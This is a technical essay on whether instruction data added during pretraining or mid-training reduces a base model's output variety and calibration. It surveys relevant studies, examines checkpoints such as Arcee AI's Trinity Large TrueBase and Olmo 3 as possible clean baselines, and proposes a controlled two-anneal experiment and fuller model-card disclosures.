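Variety is how much a model's outputs differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. A base model may write a convincing letter from a farmer but lack variety because it writes much the same letter every time. Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Variety and calibration both usually get worse in post-training. It is much less clear whether instruction data in pretraining has the same effect, because no published study seems to have measured either property just before and just after mid-training.

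### Measuring variety

One measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) averages the entropy over a response before converting it, and calls the result the branching factor.

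Entropy can be high just because a model has several ways to word one idea, so researchers also compare whole responses. The simplest comparison divides the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) by the total number of n-grams. The responses "time is a river", "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain nine two-word sequences, four of which are distinct, so they score 4/9, or 0.44.

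Changing one of the river responses to "the hours flow like a stream" would raise that score without adding an idea. Semantic clustering avoids this problem by grouping responses with the same meaning, so the three responses would still form two clusters. Researchers find the clusters with a judge model or sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The Vendi score uses embeddings to estimate how many meaningfully different responses a set contains. For sixteen responses, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all completely dissimilar.

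### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
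| Less confident | 5 | 60% | 2 (40%) | 20 points |
| More confident | 5 | 90% | 4 (80%) | 10 points |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. A low error doesn't require any knowledge. For example, a model that gives each of four options 25% and is right a quarter of the time is perfectly calibrated.

On multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the letter it chooses. Written answers need another method, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris." In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses give Paris as the answer, the confidence is 70%.

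This definition ties calibration to variety. If further training makes all 50 responses agree, but the most common answer is right no more often than before, the model has become overconfident. The link doesn't apply to poems, because they have no correct answer.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

In the best-known calibration result, OpenAI plotted GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The two agreed closely before post-training but less well afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's work as evidence that post-training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves.

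Nakkiran and colleagues found the same contrast for written answers in more than 650 tests of models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the variety of responses from the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favored 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its choices were much closer to uniform.

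They also asked the models for sequences of ten random numbers. Ten random draws from eleven numbers should contain about three repeats. The most common count was three for the base model and zero for every post-trained version. Avoiding repeats makes each number easier to predict from the earlier ones, even though the sequence looks random to people.

Predictable players are easier to beat in games. West and Potts had the models play against an opponent that knew the probability of each move and chose the best reply. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

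| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, DPO version | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced performance the least here, but it still lowered the hide-and-seek score by 45 points. This matters for base models because supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

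The loss of variety also shows up in ordinary writing. In *BARE* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model covered 19 of 20 newsgroup topics in 500 generated posts, while its instruction-tuned version covered 14. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned versions produced a substantially narrower range of stories than the base models. This was true even of Qwen2.5, whose base models tend to answer bare questions.

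More variety is not always better. In West and Potts's four poetry contests, human judges always found a base-model poem the most original but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it overall only once.

### Which stage of post-training narrows the output?

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed OLMo 2 7B through its post-training. They had another base model read ten responses to the same request in a row. If the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict, the responses are alike. Their score is:

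D = C × aₙ

aₙ is how surprising the last response remains, in bits per byte. C is lower for incoherent text, so random noise doesn't count as variety. On 150 everyday requests, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the total drop happened during supervised fine-tuning.

That share may be too high. The base model received the request without the chat template used for the later checkpoints, so some of its variety may have come from continuing the request instead of answering it. The smaller drop from fine-tuning to DPO is also less certain on these requests. Khoriaty and colleagues call it significant, but they report a p-value of 1.0 in their table.

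In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined Olmo 3 7B, which has several post-trained versions. The Think version reasons at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions were trained without fine-tuning or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

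| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The responses in Think's fine-tuning data came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's larger initial drop in variety to its narrower data. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. But the two datasets also differed in content, and both versions ended up about equally varied.

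Part of the drop in variety comes from removing errors, since a model can be wrong in many ways. Among correct answers only, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

The result also depends on how variety is measured. On story prompts, Think's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it wrote similar stories in more varied words.

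This may explain why two studies of Tülu 3 8B seem to disagree. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped ten responses per question by word overlap and found an average of 9.46 clusters for the base model, 9.02 after fine-tuning and 9.31 at the end of training, which is hardly any loss. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) used sentence embeddings and found that the model's responses were already very similar after fine-tuning, often close to paraphrases of one another. Its prompts were 100 open-ended requests known to draw similar answers, which may also explain some of the difference.

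### What is known about variety after mid-training

Karouzos and colleagues tested one Olmo 3 base checkpoint, and Khoriaty and colleagues' comparison included the OLMo 2 base model. Both checkpoints had already been through mid-training and still had a lot of variety. On story prompts, 16 responses from Olmo 3 Base had a Vendi score of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. But we can't tell from these results how much variety mid-training had already removed.

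Fortier and colleagues tested whether base models converge on the same ideas when the prompt sounds like an assistant. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B to complete metaphors about five topics, such as time and hope. When a plain prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama compared time to a wide range of things, including a rubber band and a worm.

With "Sure! Happy to help." added before the same prompt, Llama chose a river 87% of the time, Olmo chose a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen chose a thief 76% of the time. The weights had not changed, so these base models could produce either varied or repetitive output, depending on the prompt.

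Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn this convergence in pretraining and that post-training only reveals and amplifies it. That fits the results, but "pretraining" here includes any assistant text the developers added or collected, and Olmo 3 had seen assistant conversations before post-training. But three familiar metaphors, such as "Life is a journey", also made the outputs converge without any mention of an assistant. People compared time to a river long before chatbots existed, so human clichés alone may explain much of the result.

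Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more instruction-like text in pretraining. This is the most direct hint that such text narrows a base model's default output, but it comes from five metaphor topics and three models that differ in many other ways.

A comparison of older and newer base models suggests the opposite. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* likens davinci-002 to steel that is free of radioactive fallout because it was made before the first nuclear tests. The benchmark gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared their continuations with the originals on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or abstract a text is.

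The older model did well, especially on the dimension that measures whether a text refers to things explicitly or relies on the reader knowing the situation. Most other models failed on that dimension. But the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that may have trained on chatbot output, got the best English score. Its continuations differed from the real ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other.

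So possible exposure to chatbot text did not prevent a large base model from matching many human styles. But the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that exposure. Five hundred words also make the style very clear. The benchmark measures closeness to a human text, not how much repeated continuations of one text differ, so a model could match the style every time and still repeat the same plot.

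### Why instruction data could narrow the output

Next-token training teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its data. If a few chat models wrote most of the responses, the data has little variety, and a model that predicts the data well will be repetitive too. For example, all the Reddit questions in Olmo 3's mid-training data came from a single chat model.

Suppose people begin their answers to a question in eight equally common ways, an entropy of 3 bits. A chat model uses one of these openings 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If the chat model wrote the answers in 98% of the training documents that begin with this question, a perfect predictor's openings have an entropy of about 0.67 bits, which reduces the effective number of openings from 8 to 1.6. With a forum header before the question, the same predictor could still use all eight equally often.

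Using more chat models increases variety if the models have different habits. If four models contributed equally and each favored a different opening, their answers alone would have about 4.7 effective openings. Four models that all favored the same opening would provide no more variety than one.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 general examples and some metaphors, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for a metaphor about time, in the same words as in the training example, the model was still more likely to compare time to a river. A single example had far more effect when its metaphor was one the model already tended to use. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after the example was repeated five to seven times.

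A modest amount of instruction data may therefore mostly strengthen answers that were already common. But pretraining can include billions of tokens of instruction data, which quite likely contain several near-identical answers to a popular request. Post-training would then start from a model whose answers were already less varied.

### Why calibration may survive

A base model can become less varied and still be well calibrated, because next-token loss penalizes false confidence. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is:

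L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = q. If q is 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 0.98 at p = 0.9, so overconfidence increases it.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has a different optimum. If one answer is right with probability 0.6 and the only alternative with probability 0.4, a model that samples them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Always giving the first answer maximizes the average reward at 0.60, but all 50 samples then agree on an answer that is right only 60% of the time.

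Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about loss to whole answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment based only on its confidence could lower its loss. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds such improvements when they are easy to learn. This requires the model to be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

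Their reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and they tested this by comparing three checkpoints based on Mistral 7B. The base model and the fine-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Instruction data in pretraining uses the same loss as fine-tuning, so I expect it to do little harm to calibration. The good results for Qwen's base models are consistent with this, but there is no version trained without instruction data to compare them with.

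The guarantee covers only the distribution the model trains on, though. Suppose a chat model writes the answers and is right 80% of the time, and the new model learns to predict those answers with certainty. The new model's loss on that data is as low as possible, but it is 100% confident and 80% accurate. Training on correct answers avoids this problem, so checking the answers matters for calibration as well as accuracy. Web text can also teach confident mistakes, but different authors are less likely to all make the same ones.

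A checkpoint that learned to write out solutions during mid-training could also look poorly calibrated under this method, even if it would be well calibrated when answering in a single word. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step on school mathematics, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a sizeable share of the samples reached other answers.

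The chat format may also affect calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work on such models had measured calibration only in the chat format. A base checkpoint that has learned its chat template could be calibrated differently in the template than in plain text.

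### Separating the effect of annealing

Annealing could also make a model less varied, even without instruction data. A perfectly calibrated model's expected loss equals its entropy, so if annealing lowers the loss and the model remains well calibrated, its predictions must become less varied on average. Some of that narrowing is desirable, because a model that has learned the capital of France should stop suggesting other cities.

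A fair test would therefore compare two annealed checkpoints, one trained with instruction data and one without. Both should receive the same prompts at the same sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The prompts should include plain text, text with an assistant's opening, and the chat template. The test should measure variety only among responses that address the request, and measure calibration on short answers given without reasoning.

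If a checkpoint's responses to bare requests lack variety, testing it on prompts that clearly call for a human writer would show whether any loss extends to those too. Overconfidence on short answers would suggest that the checkpoint learned mistakes from the answers in its training data, or that its training included more than next-token prediction.

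## Which released checkpoints can serve as clean base models?

A checkpoint known to have been trained without instruction data would settle many open questions about base models, but few developers release anything close to one. The American company Arcee AI says it has released one. Its Trinity Large models show how useful such a checkpoint can be and how hard it is for outsiders to check that it is clean.

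### Three checkpoints from one training run

In January 2026, Arcee AI released three checkpoints of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model that has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. TrueBase was saved after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate began to fall. Base is the finished base model, after 17 trillion tokens, annealing and extra training on long documents. Preview is a chat model with light post-training.

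Arcee AI's announcement *Trinity Large* contrasts TrueBase with most "base" releases, which it says "have some instruction data baked in". The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists "Instruction data: None".

The early checkpoint, TrueBase, changes how much of the model's progress one attributes to post-training. On MMLU-Pro, TrueBase scores 51.6, Base 66.0 and Preview 75.3. With only Base and Preview, one would see a gain of about 9 points. Including TrueBase shows that the model had already gained about 14 points before post-training began, though not what caused that gain. The 9-point figure is approximate because Arcee AI tested Preview with a separate set of evaluations for chat models.

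### What was in TrueBase's training data?

The data company DatologyAI prepared the training text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of 20 trillion tokens in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of these in the same proportions, so its first phase should have lasted about 11 trillion tokens. The announcement gives the phases as 10, 4 and 3 trillion. By either account, TrueBase had not yet entered the second phase.

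VentureBeat took this as a sign of purity because "instruction data is typically introduced" in the second and third phases. That describes common practice among developers, not Trinity's training in particular. Sirovatka and colleagues write that each phase had "the same mixture", with more mathematics and code in the later ones.

DatologyAI used models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens for that mixture, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. Its methods included giving pages a more instructional tone, making them denser with information and turning them into question-answer pairs.

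Sirovatka and colleagues do not give the synthetic share of each phase, but we can work out a minimum for the first. The second and third phases hold only 7 of the 20 trillion tokens, so if all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into the mixture, at least 1 trillion must be in the first phase. If DatologyAI spread the synthetic tokens evenly across the phases, they make up 40% of each phase, or about 4 trillion of the tokens that TrueBase saw.

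Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text consists of questions and answers. If only 2% does, TrueBase's training data would include 80 billion tokens of questions and answers, or 0.8% of the total. That would be about 13 times as many tokens as Olmo 3's mid-training data includes from Tülu 3 and Flan together.

The rewriting builds on a method from *BeyondWeb* (2025), which classified 3.67% of an ordinary web corpus as conversational. Raising that share to 50% improved performance by up to 0.9 percentage points, with little further gain beyond 20%. This gives companies that prepare training data a modest incentive to add more conversational text.

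Arcee AI's claim of "None" may well be true if it uses "instruction data" to mean only chat transcripts and fine-tuning datasets. The claim is probably false if the term covers any text made of a request and a response, because the rewriting produced such pairs and the first phase had the same kind of mixture as the other phases.

The card for the finished base model is a reason not to take "Instruction data: None" too literally. Arcee AI repeats that line in *Trinity-Large-Base*, although it says this checkpoint went through the training on long documents. Sirovatka and colleagues list Flan and other instruction-style data among the 117 billion tokens for that stage. They included it to "preserve few-shot and instruction-following capabilities", which suggests that the model already had some of these capabilities before this stage. This is only a hint, because they took this part of the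 recipe from an earlier Arcee model.

TrueBase is still a better baseline than Base for many purposes. A web page rewritten as questions and answers does not have to contain an AI character, a refusal or a chat template, so TrueBase may be fairly clean for research on where the assistant persona comes from. It is a doubtful baseline for measuring how often a model answers bare questions, and its training data clearly includes text written by other models.

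### Why comparing TrueBase with Base is not enough

Arcee AI tested the TrueBase and Base checkpoints on the same benchmarks. The difference between them is not necessarily the effect of late instruction data.

| Benchmark | TrueBase | Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 48.2 | 65.2 | +17.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 66.0 | +14.4 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 91.4 | +10.9 |
| MBPP+ (Python programming) | 81.0 | 88.6 | +7.7 |
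| MMLU | 78.5 | 82.6 | +4.1 |
| HellaSwag | 88.1 | 90.1 | +2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 81.5 | 80.8 | −0.6 |

At least five things changed between the two checkpoints. The model trained on 7 trillion more tokens, which alone would probably have raised its scores. The mixture moved towards mathematics, code and science, and towards better documents within each subject. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The model then trained on long documents, including the Flan data, while the rate fell to a twentieth. Before the third phase, the developers also changed how they mixed documents within a batch, which made the loss much steadier from step to step.

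One of these changes includes instruction data, and another may too. The table gives only one difference per benchmark, so we cannot tell from it how much each change contributed. More mathematics in the mixture would explain the large gains in mathematics just as well as more worked problems would.

We also can't tell from the size of the gains how much instruction data contributed to them. At Bilibili, adding instruction data to the late training mixture of a much smaller model raised its MMLU score by more than 7 points, so instruction data could account for all of Trinity's 4-point gain. But the extra tokens and the lower learning rate might have been enough to produce that gain on their own.

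The same problem applies to behavior. If Base refused more requests than TrueBase, or called itself an AI more often, the cause could be late instruction data or the longer training, which could have taught Base more about chatbots from ordinary web pages.

### Two anneals from one checkpoint

To isolate instruction data, one can anneal two copies of the same pre-anneal checkpoint. Both copies train on the same number of tokens with the same learning-rate schedule. In one copy's mixture, instruction data replaces a small part of the text. The estimate is then:

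effect of instruction data = score of the copy annealed with it − score of the copy annealed without it

The extra training and the falling learning rate affect both copies, so neither explains the difference between them. The comparison still depends on what the instruction data replaces. If worked mathematics problems replace random web pages, the copies differ in subject as well as format. Training a third copy on the same mathematics written as ordinary prose would separate the effect of subject from the effect of format.

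Li and colleagues at Bilibili trained two copies of a model that differed only in instruction data, and concluded that the data's effect was large enough to change the rankings on public leaderboards. The scores they published for this pair come from experimental checkpoints, not from the models they released with and without instruction data. Anyone using the released models as a controlled pair should first check that they differ only in instruction data.

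Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar comparison while developing Olmo 3. They trained on 100 billion tokens of an intermediate mid-training mixture, once with instruction data and reasoning traces and once without, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The model trained on the full mixture averaged 50.7 across their base-model tests, and the other averaged 48.8. Including the instruction data and traces raised math scores by 5.6 points and code scores by 1.1.

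This comparison is less clean than Bilibili's, because the mixture without instructions also lacks the reasoning traces. Both mixtures seem to include the question-answer sets made from Reddit and Wikipedia, since Ettinger and colleagues count those sets as a separate category. The result shows that data meant for post-training raises a base model's scores, but not how much of the gain comes from instructions.

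Some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance. Ettinger and colleagues mid-trained the 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same mixture with different random seeds, then merged the results. The merged model scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. A gain of 5.6 points is well above that, but a gain of 1.1 points might not recur if the training were repeated.

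Experiments also need to control for leaked test questions. Ettinger and colleagues found whole validation or test sets in their mid-training sources, and Flan was among the worst. They compared an anneal on the original data with one on the cleaned data, and some scores were substantially lower after cleaning. But the model did better on GSM8K with the cleaned data, even though the original data contained the complete test. The Marin project saw the same thing and attributes it to the leaked questions having a different format from the test. Adding raw Flan to one copy would test the effects of instruction data and leaked questions together.

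A small lab could run such a control. *KletterMix* (2026) compared five anneals that started from the public Olmo 3 7B checkpoint at the end of its first training stage. They differed only in how much of a general dataset they replaced with German data. Each run used one machine with eight processors and 12 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the number used in the model's earlier training. The same experiment could be run with instruction data in place of the German data.

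These comparisons measured benchmark scores because developers need them to choose a mixture. None tested the more interesting question of whether the copies answer bare questions, present themselves as an AI or give varied responses.

### A study that needed a pre-anneal checkpoint

In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a comparison without this control can be. To test whether a new biology corpus of 52.6 billion tokens improved a language model, they chose Gravity-16B-A3B, from the Korean company Trillion Labs, partly because it has a pre-anneal checkpoint. They argue that much of the important learning happens during annealing, so starting before it kept the effects of another corpus from mixing with those of their own. They also knew that the model's pretraining included no biological corpus, because several of them work at Trillion Labs.

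They annealed one copy of the starting checkpoint on general and scientific text, and another on the same text plus the new corpus. The starting checkpoint scored 0.223 on their biology tests, the copy trained without the corpus scored 0.385, and the copy trained with it scored 0.499. Nearly 60% of the total gain of 0.276 appeared without the corpus, so comparing only the starting checkpoint with the copy trained on the corpus would have overstated the corpus's effect.

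The remaining 0.114 is a better estimate, but it may still be too high. Seo and colleagues added the corpus to the general text, so the second copy presumably trained on more tokens. The corpus also mixes plain descriptions with instruction tasks, and they did not test the two separately.

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), an experiment on model architecture, found an even larger gap. It started from "phoenix", a checkpoint of the open model Marin 8B from before its learning rate decayed. Mid-training with the new architecture raised the GSM8K score from 19.0 to 47.0, but the architecture added only 3.2 points compared with a matched run without it.

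### Other checkpoints to consider

The main alternatives to TrueBase differ in size, in how much their developers disclose and in how recent their web text is.

| Checkpoint | Scale | Data disclosed? | When saved | Web cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large TrueBase | 398B parameters, 13B active; 10T tokens | Types of data, but no shares by phase | Before annealing, in or at the end of phase one | Not stated |
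| Trinity Mini Pre-Anneal | 26B parameters, 3B active; 8.8T tokens | Types of data, but no shares by phase | Before annealing, after phase two | Not stated |
| Olmo 3, first stage | 7B and 32B parameters; 5.5T to 5.9T tokens | Yes, in full | Many points before mid-training | December 2024 |
| OLMo 2, first stage | 1B to 32B parameters | Yes, in full | Many points before mid-training | Mostly 2022 |
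| Pythia | Up to 12B parameters; 300B tokens | Yes, in full | Many points from start to finish | 2020 |
| DataDecide | Up to 1B parameters; 100B tokens | Yes, 25 data recipes | End of pretraining | Varies by recipe |
| Marin 8B "phoenix" | 8B parameters | Yes | Before learning-rate decay | Varies by dataset |
| Gravity-16B-A3B | 16B parameters, 3B active | Only in part | Before annealing | Unclear |
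| Models from before ChatGPT, such as BLOOM | Up to 176B parameters | Yes for BLOOM, not for all | End of training | Before late 2022 |

**Trinity Mini** is much easier to run than TrueBase. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 52 gigabytes, compared with nearly 800 for TrueBase. But this "pre-anneal" checkpoint comes from a later stage of training. Arcee AI saved it at 8.8 trillion tokens, exactly the total of its first two phases (7 and 1.8 trillion), so it had finished the second phase, which TrueBase had not begun. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, also contains no claim about instruction data.

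**Olmo 3** offers the best-documented recent alternative. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-answer pairs and chats out of the first training stage because they considered such data too scarce to matter at that scale and worried that its large effect on test scores would make their other data hard to judge. The checkpoints cover the whole run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for instance, uses them to follow the model from its untrained state through all three stages.

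Even this first stage favors assistant-like text, though less obviously. To rate web pages, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They discarded low-rated pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Some pages date from as late as the end of 2024, when people had been posting chatbot answers online for two years. The classifier could well favor pages containing those answers, although nobody seems to have measured this.

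OLMo 2 avoids most of the second problem because most of its first-stage text comes from DCLM, whose web crawls end in 2022. DCLM's filter favored text that resembled instruction data, but pages crawled before ChatGPT's release cannot contain its answers. For research on where the assistant persona comes from, having less ChatGPT text may matter more than Olmo 3's better performance.

**Pythia** is older still and used the same data mixture throughout training, so its final checkpoint has no special late phase. However, its models are weak, and a small model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the ability. We can learn little from such a failure about what instruction data would have changed.

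DataDecide has the same limitation, but unlike the others, it lets researchers check whether the difference between two data recipes is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. It includes three 1-billion-parameter models for each of its 25 recipes, identical except for the random seed (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*).

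Marin and Gravity are convenient starting points for a controlled anneal because their learning rates had not yet fallen, but they could already have seen instruction data. To find out, a user of Marin would need to search its published datasets for question-answer rewrites, and a user of Gravity would need to ask Trillion Labs. Trillion Labs also has a chat version, and its *Gravity-16B-A3B-Preview* lists a base model as its parent, so the family might support a three-way comparison like Trinity's.

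**Models trained on data from before ChatGPT**, like Pythia with its 2020 data, cannot have seen ChatGPT answers. They are useful as a contrast, as LLaMA 1 was, but they differ from current models in almost everything else, so comparing BLOOM with Qwen3.5 would repeat the TrueBase problem on a larger scale. Researchers who post-train an old model also have to check their chat data, because many popular datasets contain chatbot-written responses. It would be cleaner to train two new models with the same methods, one on web crawls from before ChatGPT and one on recent crawls. The older crawls would have to be large enough, which is harder with an earlier cutoff.

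Even models built for research may have been trained on instruction data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models to study the effects of filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data. Its annealing mixture of about 50 billion tokens deliberately included instruction-like data to expose the models to the format of the tests. That was sensible for the paper's question, and the paper states it openly, but it would be a mistake to use the models as clean baselines.

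The first-stage checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B is probably the best place to start for a group with modest resources that wants to run the two-anneal control. Its data is open, the model is large enough to answer questions, and *KletterMix* has already shown that such a group can run the procedure. TrueBase would be a valuable second test at a much larger scale for groups that can run it.

### What a model card would have to state

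A model card that labels a checkpoint "pre-trained only" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge whether it is a clean base model. The easiest facts to add are the number of tokens seen and the learning rate at that point, and Arcee AI gives both for TrueBase. A reader can tell from these whether annealing had begun, but not what the training data contained.

The card should define instruction data before giving an amount. The definition should cover chats, fine-tuning datasets, exam-style questions and web pages rewritten as questions and answers. For each type, the card should give the share of documents and the share of tokens in every phase. The developer should also name the models that wrote any synthetic text, since their style and mistakes may carry over.

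The chat template needs its own entry, which should record whether the special tokens appeared in training and, if so, whether they marked real conversations. A reader can conclude little from the statement that control tokens "were trained", as the unanswered questions about Qwen3.5-9B-Base show. Other useful entries are the latest date of each web source, the examples used to train any quality filter, and the method for removing test questions.

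The card should also describe the last data used for training before the checkpoint was saved, even if the amount was small. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six performed almost identically on tests of ability, instruction-following and refusal.

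The difference appeared only during DPO, which lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy last trained on ordinary web text, but by 24.0 points in the copy last trained on text about safety. The safety text protected the model only if it came last. The effect also nearly disappeared when the final text was a tiny fraction of all earlier training, so it may matter less for a model already trained on trillions of tokens. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should report what a checkpoint was last trained on, because tests after fine-tuning can miss it.

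A developer who considers the exact mixture a trade secret could still publish how often the checkpoint answers bare requests and how it behaves in the chat template. If the developer also released a pre-anneal checkpoint, others could repeat the measurements and run their own controls.

Most of this would fit in a few lines. With invented figures, an entry for a model like TrueBase might record that its training data included no chat transcripts or fine-tuning datasets, and that web pages rewritten as questions and answers made up 2% of its tokens and 7% of its documents. The entry would also name the chat model that rewrote those pages and give the date of the newest web page, such as June 2025. A reader could then decide whether the checkpoint is clean enough for their experiment.
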